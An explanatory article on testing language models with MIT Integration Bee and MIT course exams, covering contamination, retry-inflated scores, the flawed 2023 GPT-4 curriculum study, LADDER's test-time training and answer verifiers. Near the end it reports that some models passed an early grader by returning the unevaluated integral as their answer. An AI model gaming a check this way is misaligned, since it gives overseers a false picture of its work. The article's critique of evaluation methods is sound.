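# Human mathematics examinations as tests of language models: the MIT Integration Bee

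## The Integration Bee and the use of examinations to test machines

The MIT Integration Bee is a yearly contest in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) solve integrals, a standard kind of calculus problem, within a time limit. It began in 1981 as entertainment and is still lighthearted, with prizes in 2025 that included mathematical socks. Researchers now also give its questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and report how many the models get right. They do the same with several other mathematics competitions for people.

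It is less clear how much anyone can conclude from such a score. A student who solves 18 of 20 Bee integrals in 20 minutes is almost certainly good at calculus, and probably at a fair amount of other mathematics. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the same inference holds for a machine that learned from a large part of the public internet, quite possibly including past papers. To follow the evidence, a reader needs a little calculus, the rules of the contest and a few terms from AI research.

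### Integrals

Differentiation turns a function into its derivative, which gives the function's slope at each point. Integration reverses this and also measures areas.

A definite integral is a number: the area between a curve and the horizontal axis from one value of $x$ to another, where area below the axis counts as negative. Question 11 of the Bee's 2026 entry test is an example:

$$\int_{-1}^{1}\max\left(0,\ \sqrt{1-x^2}-\tfrac12\right)dx$$

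The curve $\sqrt{1-x^2}$ is the top half of a circle of radius 1. Subtracting one half and discarding negative values leaves the cap of the circle above height one half. A contestant who sees this can find the area with geometry instead of calculus. A 120-degree slice of the disc has area $\pi/3$, and the triangle beneath the cap has area $\sqrt3/4$. The difference, about 0.61, matches the official answer from MIT (2026).

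An indefinite integral is a formula. The task is to find an antiderivative, meaning a function whose derivative is the function in the question. Question 10 of the same test, with its answer, reads:

$$\int \frac{(x-1)^2}{2e^x+x^2+1}\,dx \;=\; x-\log(2e^x+x^2+1)$$

Here $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Anyone who doubts the answer can differentiate it. The derivative of $x$ is 1, and the derivative of the logarithm of an expression is the expression's derivative divided by the expression itself, so

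$$1-\frac{2e^x+2x}{2e^x+x^2+1} \;=\; \frac{x^2-2x+1}{2e^x+x^2+1} \;=\; \frac{(x-1)^2}{2e^x+x^2+1},$$

which is the function in the question. The check takes one line and no ingenuity. Finding the answer in the first place is another matter. The solver has to notice that $(x-1)^2$ is exactly the denominator minus the denominator's own derivative. After that the fraction splits into 1 and a standard logarithmic form, and the rest is bookkeeping, but nothing in the question points to the split. On its contest page MIT (2012) called differentiation routine and added that "applying it backward to integrate requires skill and creativity".

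The Fundamental Theorem of Calculus gives the area under a curve from $a$ to $b$ as $F(b)-F(a)$, where $F$ is an antiderivative of the function. For the curve in question 10, the area between 0 and 1 is $1-\log(2e+2)+\log 3$, or about 0.092. Adding a constant to $F$ changes neither its derivative nor $F(b)-F(a)$, which is why textbooks write "$+\,C$" after an indefinite integral. Of the 20 questions in the 2026 test, 11 are indefinite integrals and 9 are definite.

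### The contest

Andy Bernoff, an applied mathematics student at MIT, started the Bee. Graduate students in the mathematics department now write the questions and run the event each January. *MIT Integration Bee Hosts 44th Annual Competition* (2025), a report in the student newspaper The Tech, describes the current format. Any MIT student may take the qualifier, a written test of 20 integrals in 20 minutes, and the top 16 scorers advance to a tournament the next day. In 2025, 53 people entered, and the average score was 11.37.

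According to the instructions on the 2015 paper (MIT, 2015), each integral is worth one point, with no partial credit. Contestants may leave out the constant $C$ and the absolute value signs inside a logarithm. The 2012 test had 25 integrals in the same 20 minutes, which left 48 seconds for each instead of 60.

In the 2025 tournament, the 16 finalists first competed in groups of four, with five integrals per group and two minutes per integral. The top eight moved on to head-to-head matches, where the limit rose to three minutes in the quarterfinals, four in the semifinals and five in the final. The first-round paper from MIT (2026) has the same two-minute limit. Some rounds differ, such as a lightning round in 2024 for which MIT allowed one minute per integral.

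The questions get harder along with the longer limits. The 2026 qualifier opens with the integral of $\sin^{2025}(x)\cos^{2026}(x)$ from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. This looks dreadful and is zero, because the curve to the left of the axis is an upside-down mirror image of the curve to the right. The last question of that year's final, as posted by MIT, is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(\left(\frac{1}{x-2}+\frac{3}{x-4}+\frac{5}{x-6}\right)^{-2}+1\right)^{-1}dx .$$

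Its answer is $9\pi$, and the 9 is simply $1+3+5$. Seeing why takes a good deal more than a glance.

MIT's online directory has qualifiers with answers for every year from 2010 to 2026 except 2021, and papers from all four tournament rounds for 2022 to 2026. There was probably no contest in 2021, since the 2025 Bee was the 44th and an unbroken annual run from 1981 would have made it the 45th. The sixteen qualifiers have about 20 questions each, so more than 300 integrals with official answers are free to download.

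Contestants train on past qualifying exams. Karthik Vedula, who won in 2025, told The Tech that he had worked through the past ten years of them. *LADDER* (2025), a paper on models that generate their own practice problems, used a similar method. Its model altered questions from the 2010 to 2024 qualifiers to produce 9,000 variants, and was then tested on the 2025 qualifier.

### An old practice

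People were setting calculus examinations for machines about twenty years before the Bee began. The first well-known case also comes from MIT. *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (Slagle, 1961), a doctoral thesis under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, presented a program called SAINT (Symbolic Automatic Integrator). SAINT ran on an IBM 7090, a room-sized computer. It found antiderivatives with many of the methods and rules of thumb that students use, and it could handle a definite integral when that required only a trivial extra step.

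Slagle tried SAINT on 54 problems from MIT's final examinations in freshman calculus. According to Slagle's journal article of the same title, it solved 52, at an average of two minutes each, and performed at roughly the level of a good college freshman. At that pace SAINT would have finished ten integrals in the Bee's 20 minutes, if it could solve them. Bee problems often involve nested absolute values and rounding functions, which are very different from the material on a freshman final.

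SAINT could only integrate formulas, whereas a freshman who scored 52 out of 54 could presumably also explain what an integral is or set one up from a description in words. Slagle's published conclusions were accordingly practical. They covered the importance of pattern recognition, the need for more memory and better tools for handling symbols, and the finding that a commercial computer did such problems far faster and more cheaply than a person. Speed soon stopped being an issue. By 1967 Moses had a successor program, described in *Symbolic Integration*, that did most of SAINT's problems in under a second. It was an early step towards today's computer algebra systems, such as Mathematica and SymPy, which manipulate formulas by programmed rules.

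### Why researchers use examinations

Before today's chatbots, Clark and Etzioni (2016) argued in *My Computer Is an Honor Student* that standardized tests should form part of any broad measure of AI. Such tests are accessible and clearly measurable, and they allow a direct comparison with people. Their questions range from simple to hard, so a weak system can score something and a strong one still has room to improve. Clark and Etzioni wanted machines to take the examinations exactly as written, so that nobody could tailor the task to the system.

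Competitions held every year also supply new questions. The MathArena project therefore tests models on competitions soon after they take place. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that competition committees vet their problems for originality before anyone attempts them. Running more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions cost only about $2,000 in fees to model providers, whereas Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions for AI systems, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors.

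The Bee was not among the seven, though it has most of the same attractions: checkable answers, a range of difficulty, new papers each January and at least some published human results. The competitions that appear most often beside it are these:

- The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a high-school competition with numerical answers; researchers usually pool its two yearly papers of 15 questions into one test of 30.
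- The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is a harder high-school contest, whose February round supplies about 30 questions with a single final answer.
- The Putnam competition is a contest for undergraduates in North America, with 12 problems that call for proofs.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) brings together national teams of school students every July for six problems, also with proofs.

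Contestants in the Integration Bee give only final answers, which take much less work to grade than proofs. A program can compare a final answer with the key in a moment. For proofs, MathArena had two expert judges grade each solution independently, using a marking scheme that the experts first had to write. However, a model can reach a right answer by recognising a pattern or trying many cases, and graders cannot tell from the final answer alone which method it used.

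The computer scientist Ernest Davis has raised a more basic objection, which Clark and Etzioni discuss. Because people write examinations for other people, they test what people find difficult and leave out what they can assume every candidate knows, which may be just what a machine lacks. Clark and Etzioni replied that examinations test ordinary knowledge indirectly. For example, a school science question about two plants, one by a sunny window and one in a dark room, is hard to answer without knowing that windows let in light and that an experiment varies one thing at a time. This reply is fair for school science but much weaker for the Bee, because answering question 10 requires no knowledge of the world. The question is hard for students because they must spot the right rearrangement within a minute, which need not be hard for a machine in the same way.

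### Language models and their scores

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It writes by choosing a piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous body of text, the training data. A reasoning model has had further training, much of it on problems with checkable answers, which leads it to write out long working before giving an answer. Reasoning models are now the only serious candidates for mathematics, and MathArena leaves out other models because they consistently do worse.

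A language model usually chooses each next piece of text partly at random, so the same model may solve an integral on one try and fail on the next. Researchers handle this with two measures that are easy to confuse. Single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1, is the share of questions a model answers correctly on one try. Balunovic and colleagues estimate it by having each model answer every question four times and averaging the results. A best-of-k score, or pass@k, counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ tries is correct.

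The gap between the two can be huge. Imagine a model that gets each of the 20 integrals right on exactly one try out of four. Its single-attempt accuracy is 25 percent and its best-of-4 score is 100 percent. More generally, if a model has probability $p$ of solving a question on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.3$ and $k=10$ that is about 97 percent. To profit from this in practice, someone has to pick out the correct try without the answer key, which takes a verifier, a program that decides whether a proposed answer is correct. Human contestants hand in one answer per question on the qualifier, so single-attempt accuracy is the closer counterpart to their scores. (The 2012 tournament did let contestants offer two solutions to an integral, a best-of-2 rule of a sort.)

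Another complication is leakage, also known as contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. MathArena's organisers use "contamination" more widely, to include cases where developers choose a model's settings, or choose between models, by looking at scores on the test itself. The simplest protection against leakage is to use a test published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which no new text entered its training data. Students sat the 2026 qualifier on 20 January, and the paper was online with its answers by 26 January. A model with a cutoff in December 2025 cannot have been trained on that paper, and without web access it cannot look up the answers during the test. A model with a cutoff six months later may have been trained on it.

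*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, applies the same argument to the AIME papers of February 2025, but claims only that a recent test can help reduce the risk for models with an earlier cutoff. Some risk remains because a new question may differ from older ones only in its numbers. For example, Question 8 of the 2015 qualifier was the integral of $2015^x$. Earlier Bees probably didn't use that number, but the method is the same for any positive base other than 1 and is standard in calculus textbooks.

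Leakage is one threat to validity, meaning how well a score supports a given conclusion. The same score can support some conclusions better than others. Suppose a model gets 18 of the 20 integrals in the 2026 qualifier right. Concluding that it would solve about nine in ten of next year's integrals requires assuming that next year's paper will resemble this year's, that 20 questions are enough to estimate its success rate, and that the model had not seen the answers. Concluding that it reasons well in mathematics requires all of this and also some reason to think that integrals are representative of the rest of the subject.

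## Scores reported for language models on MIT examinations

In March 2025, *LADDER* reported that a fairly small language model scored 90 percent on that year's qualifier, or 18 of 20 integrals. The same model averaged 73 percent with one try at each integral. The gain came from going back to the integrals the model had missed, training it further on similar ones, and counting a question as solved the first time a correct answer appeared.

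The credit such a score deserves depends on how many tries the model had and how anyone knew a try had failed. Both issues had come up two years earlier, over a much more famous claim about MIT examinations.

### The MIT curriculum study of 2023

Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could answer every question on a test drawn from MIT coursework in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). They had collected 4,550 questions with solutions from the problem sets, midterms and final examinations of 30 courses, including 203 from Calculus I, the subject of Slagle's 1961 experiment. For the test, they picked 288 questions at random from those that had a solution and no image.

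GPT-4 did not get to 100 percent in one go. It first answered each question with no help, and a second call to GPT-4 graded the answer from 0 to 5. Any question without full marks went on to the next stage, where the model tried again with more assistance:

| Stage | What the stage added | Share solved so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the model saw only the question | 90% |
| 2 | The three most similar questions in the collection, with their solutions | 93% |
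| 3 | An instruction to reason step by step | 95% |
| 4 | A request to find and correct faults in the previous answer | 97% |
| 5 | An instruction to answer as one of several kinds of expert | 100% |

The model had credit for about 259 questions after the first stage and gained the other 29 or so later. Only the questions it failed went forward, so its total could never fall, and nobody rechecked any answer to which GPT-4 had wrongly given full marks.

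The paper was posted online on 15 June 2023 and spread quickly on Twitter. Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three MIT seniors in EECS, found it the next morning. They write that they began to doubt the method within an hour and the dataset within two hours.

The critics found that some of the questions could not be answered. A Chinese news report that reproduces much of the critique, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), puts the number at ten or more, roughly 4 percent of the test. One question was presented as a variation on "problem 2", but problem 2 was missing. Another required access to a live computer terminal, and one entry was a statement with no question. Nobody can earn full marks on these, so a perfect score had to mean that the grading was wrong or that solutions were reaching the model.

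The model certainly received solutions to some test questions. The second stage gave it the three most similar questions in the collection with their answers, a common technique called few-shot prompting. This is reasonable as long as the examples differ from the question being asked. But the collection contained duplicates and near-duplicates, including 14 within the test itself, so an example was sometimes identical to the question. Chowdhuri and colleagues compared this to handing a student the answers just before the test.

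The retries were a subtler problem. 新智元 reprints the part of the program that ran the expert stage. The program used three experts per question, and each had up to three tries and, if all of those failed, two more after a round of criticism, for up to 15 graded answers per question. The grader compared each answer with the official solution. One of the criticism prompts stated that the model's last answer was incorrect. The model did not see the official solution at this stage, but the comparison with it determined when the model should try again and when it could stop.

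That matters most for multiple-choice questions, which made up 16 percent of the test. Take a question with four options and a model that guesses blindly. The chance that at least one of 15 independent guesses is right is

$$1-\left(\tfrac34\right)^{15}\approx 0.987 .$$

A student who guessed blindly 15 times on each multiple-choice question and kept the best answer would score 99 percent. This figure is only a guide, because a model's tries are not independent and it may well repeat the same wrong option. But a score obtained this way is still weak evidence of knowledge.

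Not every fault helped GPT-4. The same stretch of code also swapped two inputs, so one of the prompts had the examination question where the name of an expert belonged, and the expert's name where the question belonged.

For their critique, Chowdhuri and colleagues also reran the first stage, in which the model saw only the question, and had people grade the answers. Of the 96 answers they had checked, about 58 percent were correct and 32 percent were wrong, with the rest invalid or mostly correct. The original paper reported 90 percent correct for this stage. The new grades were provisional and came partly from volunteers, and the three students had not finished double-checking them. Still, leaked examples and retries can't explain the gap, because the first stage involved neither. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 graded its own answers too leniently. If so, the paper's other figures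 based on GPT-4's grading are also suspect, including 91 percent on the question parts from Calculus I.

Iddo Drori of Boston University, the paper's last author, withdrew it on 24 June, nine days after it was posted. The withdrawal notice says only that the authors lacked permission to release the data or a model trained on it. The same day, three co-authors, all MIT professors, issued a statement. According to the technology news site Wccftech (2023), they said that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing of problems that needed correcting. iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises reporting by the Chronicle of Higher Education, adds that MIT instructors had not given permission for the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured one of the three professors that they had.

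The official reason for the withdrawal was rights to the data, not the score. The professors were blunter and ended their statement with the remark that GPT-4 "cannot get an MIT degree". According to 新智元, the students made the narrower claim that a language model might well be able to pass these courses, but the paper had not shown it.

### One try at 300 integrals

*Could an LLM Qualify for the MIT Integration Bee?* (Gregg, 2025), the first of the Bee studies, tested eleven setups of OpenAI and Anthropic models on 300 integrals from the qualifiers of 2010 to 2024. Each setup had one attempt at each integral. Another model, which had the official solutions, marked the answers. Gregg collected the results in July and August 2024, so none of the models is current.

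| Setup | Correct out of 300 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a condensed calculus textbook | 173 | 58 (53 in the text) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 145 | 48 |
| GPT-4o, low temperature | 141 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini with a full calculus textbook | 129 | 43 |
| GPT-4o, high temperature | about 129 | about 43 |
| GPT-4o, default settings | 117 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 105 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 33 |
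| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90 | 30 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59 | 20 |

The top row contains a mistake. Gregg gives the best result as 53 percent and also as 173 out of 300, which is 58 percent. The other numbers favour 173. Gregg states that the high- and low-temperature versions of GPT-4o averaged 45 percent, which puts the high-temperature version at about 129 correct. With 173 in the top row, the mean of all eleven setups is then 115, exactly as reported. With 53 percent, or 159 correct, it would be 114. This is thin evidence, but 53 looks like the slip. (Elsewhere the text puts GPT-4o mini seven answers behind GPT-4o, when the counts differ by twelve.)

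The prompt for every integral began "Provide the solution only", which affects what the scores measure. That instruction hinders a language model far more than it would hinder a student. Each new piece of a model's text depends on what it has already written, so written working serves as scratch paper. If the prompt forbids working, the model has to begin the antiderivative straight away. For question 10 of the 2026 qualifier, it would have to start writing $x-\log(\ldots)$ without first writing down how the fraction splits. A contestant also hands in only an answer, but can write out the working first.

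Gregg had practical reasons for the restriction. Model providers charge by the amount of text, and the experiment, which cost $125, had no research budget. Gregg also asked ChatGPT whether short answers would help it stay on task, and it agreed, but its agreement is not really evidence that they would. The paper acknowledges that longer responses might well have been better. It seems safest to treat these scores as a low estimate of what the models could do with integrals in 2024.

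The temperature results also need caution. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each next piece of text. GPT-4o scored 39 percent at its default setting and 47 percent at 0.1, which is close to no randomness. The version at 0.9 also beat the default, by about four points, which would not be expected if less randomness simply meant better integration. Each setup went through the questions only once, so part of these gaps may be variation between runs. Gregg says that the finding needs retesting.

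Access to a textbook, *Calculus* by the MIT mathematician Gilbert Strang, made the biggest difference. With the full text, GPT-4o mini solved 24 more integrals than without it. The full text was too expensive to use with GPT-4o, so Gregg used ChatGPT to help compress it into 37 dense pages, with which GPT-4o solved 56 more. The models Gregg calls "trained" were ordinary models that could consult a book while answering, so their scores are open-book scores. The fair comparison is therefore 39 or 47 percent for GPT-4o against 48 percent for Claude 3 Opus.

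In a second project, *AntiderivBench*, Piotrowski and Yang turned integration problems from the Bee into a standing test for models. They tested both leading commercial models and smaller open ones, and also altered the problems to make harder versions. Their abstract does not give the scores. The benchmark covers indefinite integration, so even a perfect result would not show how well a model handles definite integrals, which make up nearly half of the 2026 qualifier.

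Piotrowski and Yang also suggest using the benchmark in training, since a program can check each answer and the result can serve as a reward. The 2025 experiments on the Bee used this kind of reward.

### Learning from easier integrals

Toby Simonds and Akira Yoshiyama of Tufa Labs, who wrote *LADDER*, wanted a model to improve at integration without human solutions to learn from. Their tool was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the version they used, the model answers each question several times. Attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the training then works with the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others in its group of $G$ attempts:

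$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an integral, two of them succeed, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about $+1.7$, and each wrong one about $-0.6$. Training then shifts the model's internal numbers so that text like the two correct attempts becomes more likely and text like the other six less so. (There is also a reward for putting the answer in the right format, and two terms in the full formula keep any one step from changing the model too much.)

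If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the integral. Training on very hard questions can therefore fail to improve the model, however long it runs, so the model needs questions that it gets right some of the time.

*LADDER*'s solution is to have the model write such questions itself. The model starts with a hard integral and produces easier variants, then easier variants of those, forming a tree. Just asking for an easier integral led to a lot of repetition, so Simonds and Yoshiyama first had the model compile a long list of possible changes, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. Each prompt then suggested three to five of these changes and asked for ten variants. They also varied the temperature and told the model to think like a particular mathematician, such as Euler or Gauss.

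The results were not always easier. The paper's own illustration of one branch is

$$\int\frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int\frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int\frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx \;\to\; \int\frac{1}{x^2}\,dx .$$

The first denominator is $(x^2+1)^2$, so the original integrand simplifies to $1/(x^2+1)$, whose antiderivative is $\arctan x$. The first "easier" variant is much harder, because its antiderivative needs logarithms as well as arctangents, with $\sqrt2$ throughout. The second variant is the original integrand, already simplified. The paper acknowledges that some variants are too hard, and reports that in one experiment a computer algebra system could not solve about 8 percent of them within five seconds. Such questions waste computing time but do little harm, because when every attempt fails there is no reward to learn from.

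A program decides which attempts to reward by comparing each proposed answer with a numerical estimate of the integral. This requires no official answer, so the model can train on questions that nobody has solved.

Simonds and Yoshiyama first tried the method on Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model with about three billion parameters. They used 10 integrals for training and 100 for testing, and the model generated around 500 variants of each training integral. Its test score rose from 1 percent to 82 percent. The starting score was low because they had chosen integrals that GPT-4o could solve and the small model could not. For comparison, they also trained the model on the 10 original integrals without variants. Its score never passed 3 percent and fell to zero within 30 steps.

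Repeated tries hardly helped the untrained model either. It solved 2 percent of the integrals with ten tries at each. With a 1 percent chance of success per try on every integral, it would have solved almost 10 percent, assuming the tries were independent. So its chance on most of the integrals must have been close to zero, and retries cannot explain the improvement in this experiment.

For the Bee, the researchers moved to a larger model with about seven billion parameters (7B), a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that had already learned to write out long reasoning from the answers of a much bigger model, DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on the 9,000 variants of integrals from earlier qualifiers. This time the trees of variants had only two levels, because a third level produced trivial questions. In the prompts, the researchers requested that 70 percent of the variants be easier and 30 percent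 equally difficult.

On the 2025 qualifier, the 7B model scored 50 percent before this training and 73 percent after. GPT-4o scored 42 percent, close to the 39 to 47 percent that Gregg found on older exam papers, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 80 percent. An earlier version of *LADDER* attributed the 80 percent to o1-mini, a smaller model. The paper also gives 15 to 30 percent as typical for human contestants, without citing a source.

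The 73 percent figure is an average over three runs of 20 questions each, and corresponds to 44 correct answers out of 60. The rise from 50 percent means about five more correct integrals per examination. It is the most solid of the paper's results on the Bee because it comes from single attempts at questions that did not appear among the practice variants. However, the researchers chose the 70–30 mix by experimenting with different proportions, and they do not specify which questions they used to compare them. If they used the 2025 qualifier, they fitted the mix to the test, which MathArena's organisers would count as contamination.

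### From 73 to 90 percent

The last step, which Simonds and Yoshiyama call Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), applied only to the questions the trained model had failed. For each one, the model generated about 800 variants and trained on them for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The question counted as solved if the model answered the original correctly at any point during this training. The researchers restored the model to its earlier state before moving on to the next failed question.

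TTRL solved "3-4 additional problems" and raised the score from 73 to 90 percent. The gain is 17 points, although each of the 20 questions is worth 5, probably because 73 percent is an average of three runs. If the runs had 14, 15 and 15 correct answers, for instance, the first needed four more to reach 18, or 90 percent, and the others needed three.

Two questions defeated the model to the end. *LADDER* describes them as among the most complex on the paper and very difficult for an undergraduate. One of them was

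$$\int\frac{e^{2x}(x^2+x)}{(xe^x)^4+1}\,dx .$$

The substitution $v=xe^x$ simplifies the integral. The derivative of $v$ is $(x+1)e^x$, and multiplying this by $v$ gives the numerator. The integral becomes $\int v/(v^4+1)\,dv$, which is $\tfrac12\arctan(v^2)$, or $\tfrac12\arctan(x^2e^{2x})$.

The other had an endless nest of roots:

$$\int\sqrt[3]{x\sqrt[4]{x\sqrt[5]{x\sqrt[6]{x\cdots}}}}\;dx$$

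For positive $x$, the nested expression is a single power of $x$. The outermost $x$ contributes $\tfrac13$ to the exponent, the next contributes $\tfrac1{3\cdot4}$, the one after that $\tfrac1{3\cdot4\cdot5}$, and so on. The sum is $2\left(\tfrac1{3!}+\tfrac1{4!}+\tfrac1{5!}+\cdots\right)$. Since $e=1+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac1{3!}+\cdots$, this equals $2\left(e-\tfrac52\right)=2e-5$. The function to integrate is therefore $x^{2e-5}$, and the answer is $x^{2e-4}/(2e-4)$.

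How much of the gain from 73 to 90 percent came from practice on variants, and how much from having so many tries? The paper does not state how often the model attempted each examination question during the 100 steps. Suppose it was once per step, with the same chance of success $p$ every time. The formula for best-of-k scores, $1-(1-p)^k$, then gives these chances of at least one success:

| Chance per try ($p$) | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
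|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

In the middle row, the model has a 1 percent chance of solving the question on each try, but with 100 tries it would get credit more often than not. The trained model failed between five and six questions per run on average. If it had a 1 percent chance per try on each of them, retries alone would solve about 3.4 on average, which equals the entire gain that *LADDER* attributes to TTRL.

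This does not prove that retries were responsible. The real value of $p$ could be far below 1 percent, as it must have been for most of the integrals in the Llama experiment. The timing of the successes also doesn't show whether retries or learning produced them. The questions that TTRL solved took between 3 and 30 steps. That could happen if the model was learning from its practice, or if it learned nothing and had a 5 to 10 percent chance on every try, since its first success would then take 10 to 20 tries on average.

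Simonds and Yoshiyama ran two comparisons relevant to this question. In one, they applied TTRL to the original 7B model, without the earlier training on variants of old qualifiers. After 100 steps it had solved none of the questions that the trained model solved with TTRL. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, because with a 1 percent chance per try on those three or four questions, the original model should have solved about two. But it was weaker than the trained model and probably had less chance on the hardest integrals. Its failure shows that the earlier training was necessary. It doesn't show whether the trained model could have solved the same questions with 100 ordinary tries and no further practice.

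The other comparison tests this by giving the trained model 100 tries per question with no practice in between. The paper reports that TTRL beat this best-of-100 score. That score should replace 73 percent as the baseline for judging TTRL, because the effect of the extra practice is the difference between it and 90 percent. The paper shows the comparison in a chart but doesn't state the best-of-100 score in its text. The extra practice can account for at most three or four questions on one 20-question exam.

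TTRL also takes far more computation than the same number of plain tries. It kept the settings of the earlier training, where each step used a batch of 128, so 100 steps require at least 12,800 practice answers for every failed question, in addition to writing 800 variants. If each try had a 0.1 percent chance of success, 100 tries would produce a correct answer about one time in ten, while 12,800 would almost always produce one. Success within 12,800 tries would show little about a model's calculus, but a claim that practice uses computing power better than repetition does needs a comparison at equal computation.

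In one respect TTRL is on much firmer ground than the MIT curriculum study, which used the official solutions to decide when GPT-4 should try again. An integral can be checked numerically without an official solution, so in principle TTRL could work on an examination whose answers had not been released. *LADDER* is a little unclear about how the official solutions were used. It says that the numerical check decided when TTRL had solved a question, but also that the final results on the Bee came from direct comparison with the official solutions. Either way, a reliable check is an advantage. Contestants have a weaker form of it, since they can differentiate an answer if they have time.

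The abstract of *LADDER* says that the 90 percent score reached with TTRL surpasses o1's performance. *LADDER* later notes that o1, unlike the model using TTRL, had no numerical checker, and asks readers to treat the comparison as a general baseline rather than a strict head-to-head. Because o1 made only one attempt at each question, the corresponding score for the 7B model is 73 percent, below o1's 80 percent.

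## How an answer to an integral is marked

For every score in the previous section, a person or a program had to decide which answers were right. *LADDER* also used a program's marks as training rewards. A verifier has to do more than match text against a key, because one integral can have many correct answers.

### Correct answers that look different

Question 4 of the 2018 qualifier, with the official answer from MIT, is

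$$\int\frac{dx}{\tan x+\cot x}=\tfrac12\sin^2x .$$

The function in the question equals $\sin x\cos x$, or $\tfrac12\sin 2x$. A contestant who integrates the second form gets $-\tfrac14\cos 2x$, which looks different from the official answer. But $\cos 2x=1-2\sin^2x$, so the contestant's answer equals the official one minus $\tfrac14$. The two have the same derivative, so both are correct.

Other answers are correct only on part of the number line. Question 6 of the 2026 qualifier asks for the integral of $\sqrt{1+\cosh x}$, where $\cosh x$ is $(e^x+e^{-x})/2$. MIT's official answer is $2\sqrt2\sinh(x/2)$, where $\sinh x$ is $(e^x-e^{-x})/2$. A natural substitution leads instead to $2\sqrt{\cosh x-1}$, which equals the official answer for positive $x$ but has the opposite sign for negative $x$. Its derivative therefore also has the wrong sign for negative $x$.

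Whether an answer that is correct on only part of the integrand's domain earns the point depends on the rules. Central Connecticut State University's integration bee accepts any answer that is correct on some open interval, however short. MIT's 2015 instructions excuse only a missing constant and missing absolute value signs in logarithms. MIT's official keys can omit the absolute value signs too. For example, the 2022 key gives the integral of $x/(1-x^4)$ as $\tfrac14\log\frac{1+x^2}{1-x^2}$, which is real only for $x$ between $-1$ and 1.

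### Comparison with the official key

A program that compares text would reject $-\tfrac14\cos 2x$ if the answer key gave an equivalent antiderivative in a different form. A person can usually see that the two forms agree, and a program can subtract one from the other and check whether the difference is constant. Either way, the key must be for the same question the model was given.

In one case it may not have. One of the two integrals that defeated the model in *LADDER* appears there as an endless nest of a cube root, a fourth root, a fifth root and so on. In question 12 of the official 2025 paper from MIT, the roots have the indices 3/1, 4/2, 5/3 and 6/4, where a root of index 4/2 means the power 2/4. The exponents of $x$ then add up to

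$$\tfrac13+\tfrac16+\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{15}+\cdots=1,$$

so the whole nest is just $x$, and the answer is $x^2/2$. The version in *LADDER* has the answer $x^{2e-4}/(2e-4)$. If the model received that version, a correct solution would have failed against the official key. The mistake could also be only in the printed paper.

### Differentiating the answer

A computer algebra system can check an antiderivative without an answer key. It differentiates the answer, which removes any added constant, then subtracts the function in the question and tries to simplify the difference to zero. The simplification is the hard part, and mathematicians have known since the 1960s that no program can decide for every formula whether it equals zero. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026), a project that builds a catalogue of integrals by differentiating huge numbers of functions, relies on derivatives being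 easy to compute in SymPy even where simplification is difficult.

This method therefore rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it may reject a right one because the program could not complete the proof. In *Func-JEPA* (2026), a paper on neural networks that manipulate functions, the solver counts an integral as solved only when SymPy confirms the derivative, which happened for 91.7 percent of 300 test functions.

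The program must also be able to read the answer. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, a follow-up to *LADDER*, found that their untrained model often wrote invalid SymPy code. Its measured score on a set of simple integrals started low, but its accuracy was 54 percent once they allowed for formatting. Such a model can improve its score a great deal by learning SymPy's notation, without learning any calculus. Simonds and colleagues therefore checked the answers by hand for their final results on the Bee.

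### Comparing numbers

Simonds and Yoshiyama wanted a method that would also work for problems with no symbolic solver, so the verifier in *LADDER* compares numbers. Given a proposed antiderivative $F$ of a function $f$, it takes these steps:

1. Choose five random points between $-10$ and 10, and centre an interval of length 0.1 on each.
2. For each interval, from $a$ to $b$, compute $F(b)-F(a)$ and estimate the area under $f$ numerically.
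3. Accept the answer if the two numbers differ by no more than 1 percent on all five intervals.

If a point lies near a singularity, where values change abruptly or overflow, the program chooses another. Each check can take at most two seconds. After a timeout the program draws new points, and after three such retries it marks the answer unverifiable.

In early versions of the marking program, some models passed by returning the original integral, unevaluated, as their answer. This presumably worked because the program computed the same area twice and got matching results. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers and other degenerate forms.

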